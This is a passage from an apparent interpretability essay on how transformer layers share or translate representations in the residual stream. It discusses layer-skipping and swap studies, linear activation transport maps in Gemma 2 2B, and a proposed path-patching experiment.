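If neither layer responds to what the other writes, both expressions equal $x + f(x) + g(x)$. Swapping the layers then has no effect, whatever codes they use for their own output. This result shows only that each layer can still read the earlier signals in $x$, which the swap doesn't change.

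In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on maths problems and measured how much each later layer's writes changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later writes much less than skipping one in the first half, though it affected the model's prediction about as much. The second half also had almost no effect on computations at later tokens. They conclude that the layers in the second half mostly make independent adjustments to the next-word prediction.

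Their finding can't explain all of the earlier results, because Sun and colleagues also rearranged layers in the first half, where layers do build on one another. If the coordinates changed sharply from one layer to the next, skipping a few of those layers would do great damage, because the skipped layers would no longer convert one set of coordinates into the next. The gradual decline therefore fits a slow drift in the coordinates better than a separate code for each layer.

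The result also depends on the kind of swap. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares replacing one layer with a copy of another and exchanging the positions of the two. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement changed the output very little for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, with a divergence below 0.10, but the divergence for the first two layers was 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests led to different choices of which layers to remove. Removing the layers chosen by the replacement test did several times more damage than removing those chosen by the exchange test. In Llama-3.1-8B there was no such difference.

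Replacing one layer with another tests whether the two do the same thing, but layers can share a code without doing the same thing, just as two people can both speak French without saying the same things. Swapping two layers' positions tests whether their order matters. Both experiments measure only the final output, so neither identifies a signal that one layer writes and another reads.

### What a linear map carries forward

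Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, look at signals more directly. They fitted linear maps that predict the stream vector at one layer of Gemma 2 2B from the vector $k$ layers earlier at the same token:

$$\hat{v}_{\ell+k} = T\,v_\ell + b$$

They then checked how well the prediction reproduced individual features, by taking its dot product with each feature's decoder direction and comparing the result with the real value. A good match suggests that the network carried the feature forward linearly, while a poor one suggests that the layers in between computed it or changed it nonlinearly.

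The maps reproduced many layer 10 features from one or four layers earlier, accounting for more than 95% of their variation. Fewer features were this predictable over longer distances, and the match was generally worse for layer 20. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add new features while keeping old ones, but later layers replace old features to make room.

They also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions take part in this transport. From the correlations $\rho_i$ between matched directions in the two layers, they computed

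$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

| Layers travelled to reach layer 10 | Effective dimensions | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,291 | 56% |

These figures need caution because the formula measures how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not how high it is. A map that predicted every direction equally badly would still have a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 2,304. The intervention results are easier to interpret. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the real vectors at five of 256 positions with predictions from ten layers earlier, which did 7.1% as much damage as setting those vectors to zero. Predictions from fewer than five layers earlier did less than 1.2% as much.

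A linear map like this can stretch and turn directions as well as copy them, so the network can carry a feature perfectly from layer 6 to layer 10 but represent it along a different direction there. The map may also predict a feature that the network did not carry forward, because the current word influences both layers. The study covers one model and a selected set of high-quality features, and it leaves out whatever attention heads move between positions.

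### Whether a translated code is still shared

Suppose "French" has one direction in layer 4 and another in layer 12. If a single map converts every layer-4 signal to its layer-12 counterpart, the two layers share a vocabulary, much as a text stored in two file formats is the same text. If "French", "plural" and "question" each need a separate conversion, it is more natural to say that the layers have different codes and that some components between them convert signals from one to the other.

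This distinction is meaningful only if the map is restricted. In a stream with 768 dimensions, a linear map can send any 768 independent directions to any 768 directions you choose, so it can perfectly translate hundreds of unrelated signals. A rotation is much harder to fit by accident because it has to preserve every angle. The map should also be tested on signals that weren't used to fit it. Oskin's rotation meets both conditions, which makes it the best evidence for one vocabulary whose coordinates rotate with depth, but so far that evidence comes from small models of a single design.

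Many of the other results don't show whether there is one vocabulary or several. The tuned lens uses a separate map for each layer, and each map is evaluated against the model's output. The France and China swaps used a different pair of J-lens vectors at each layer, so the method already included any translation needed between layers.

Even a perfect map between layers wouldn't show that components use it. A head in layer 12 receives the stream as it is, and no component applies the investigator's rotation to it. If the head responds only to layer 12's direction for "French", it can't read a signal written in layer 4's direction until a component in between has read that signal and written it again in layer 12's direction. The early writer and the late reader then share a code only through that intermediary, and fewer components can read the early signal than its presence in the stream suggests.

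An experiment could decide this by delivering signals directly to individual readers. A researcher would take several hundred signals written around layer 4, choose readers around layer 12, and use path patching to give each reader one signal at a time without anything that the layers in between had added in response to it. The signals would come in three versions:

| Version of the signal | What it would mean if this were the first version that worked for most readers |
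|---|---|
| Unchanged | The two depths use the same directions |
| Converted by a map fitted only to other signals | They share a vocabulary but use different coordinates |
| Converted by a map fitted to that signal alone | They have separate codes, which intermediate components connect |

A version of a signal works if the reader responds to it as it does to the same signal in an ordinary run, and doesn't respond that way to a signal for something else, such as "German" instead of "French". Whether a signal needs conversion may depend on the signal. Information about the current word probably works unchanged, since Wang found that every layer of GPT-2 small reads the token embedding. More abstract concepts, which form over several layers, are more likely to need conversion.

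Oskin's models with a built-in rotation would be a good first test of the method. The researcher knows which rotation separates the two halves, so a signal moved from one half to the other should work only after it is converted. If the experiment didn't show this, its results on an ordinary model would be weak evidence.
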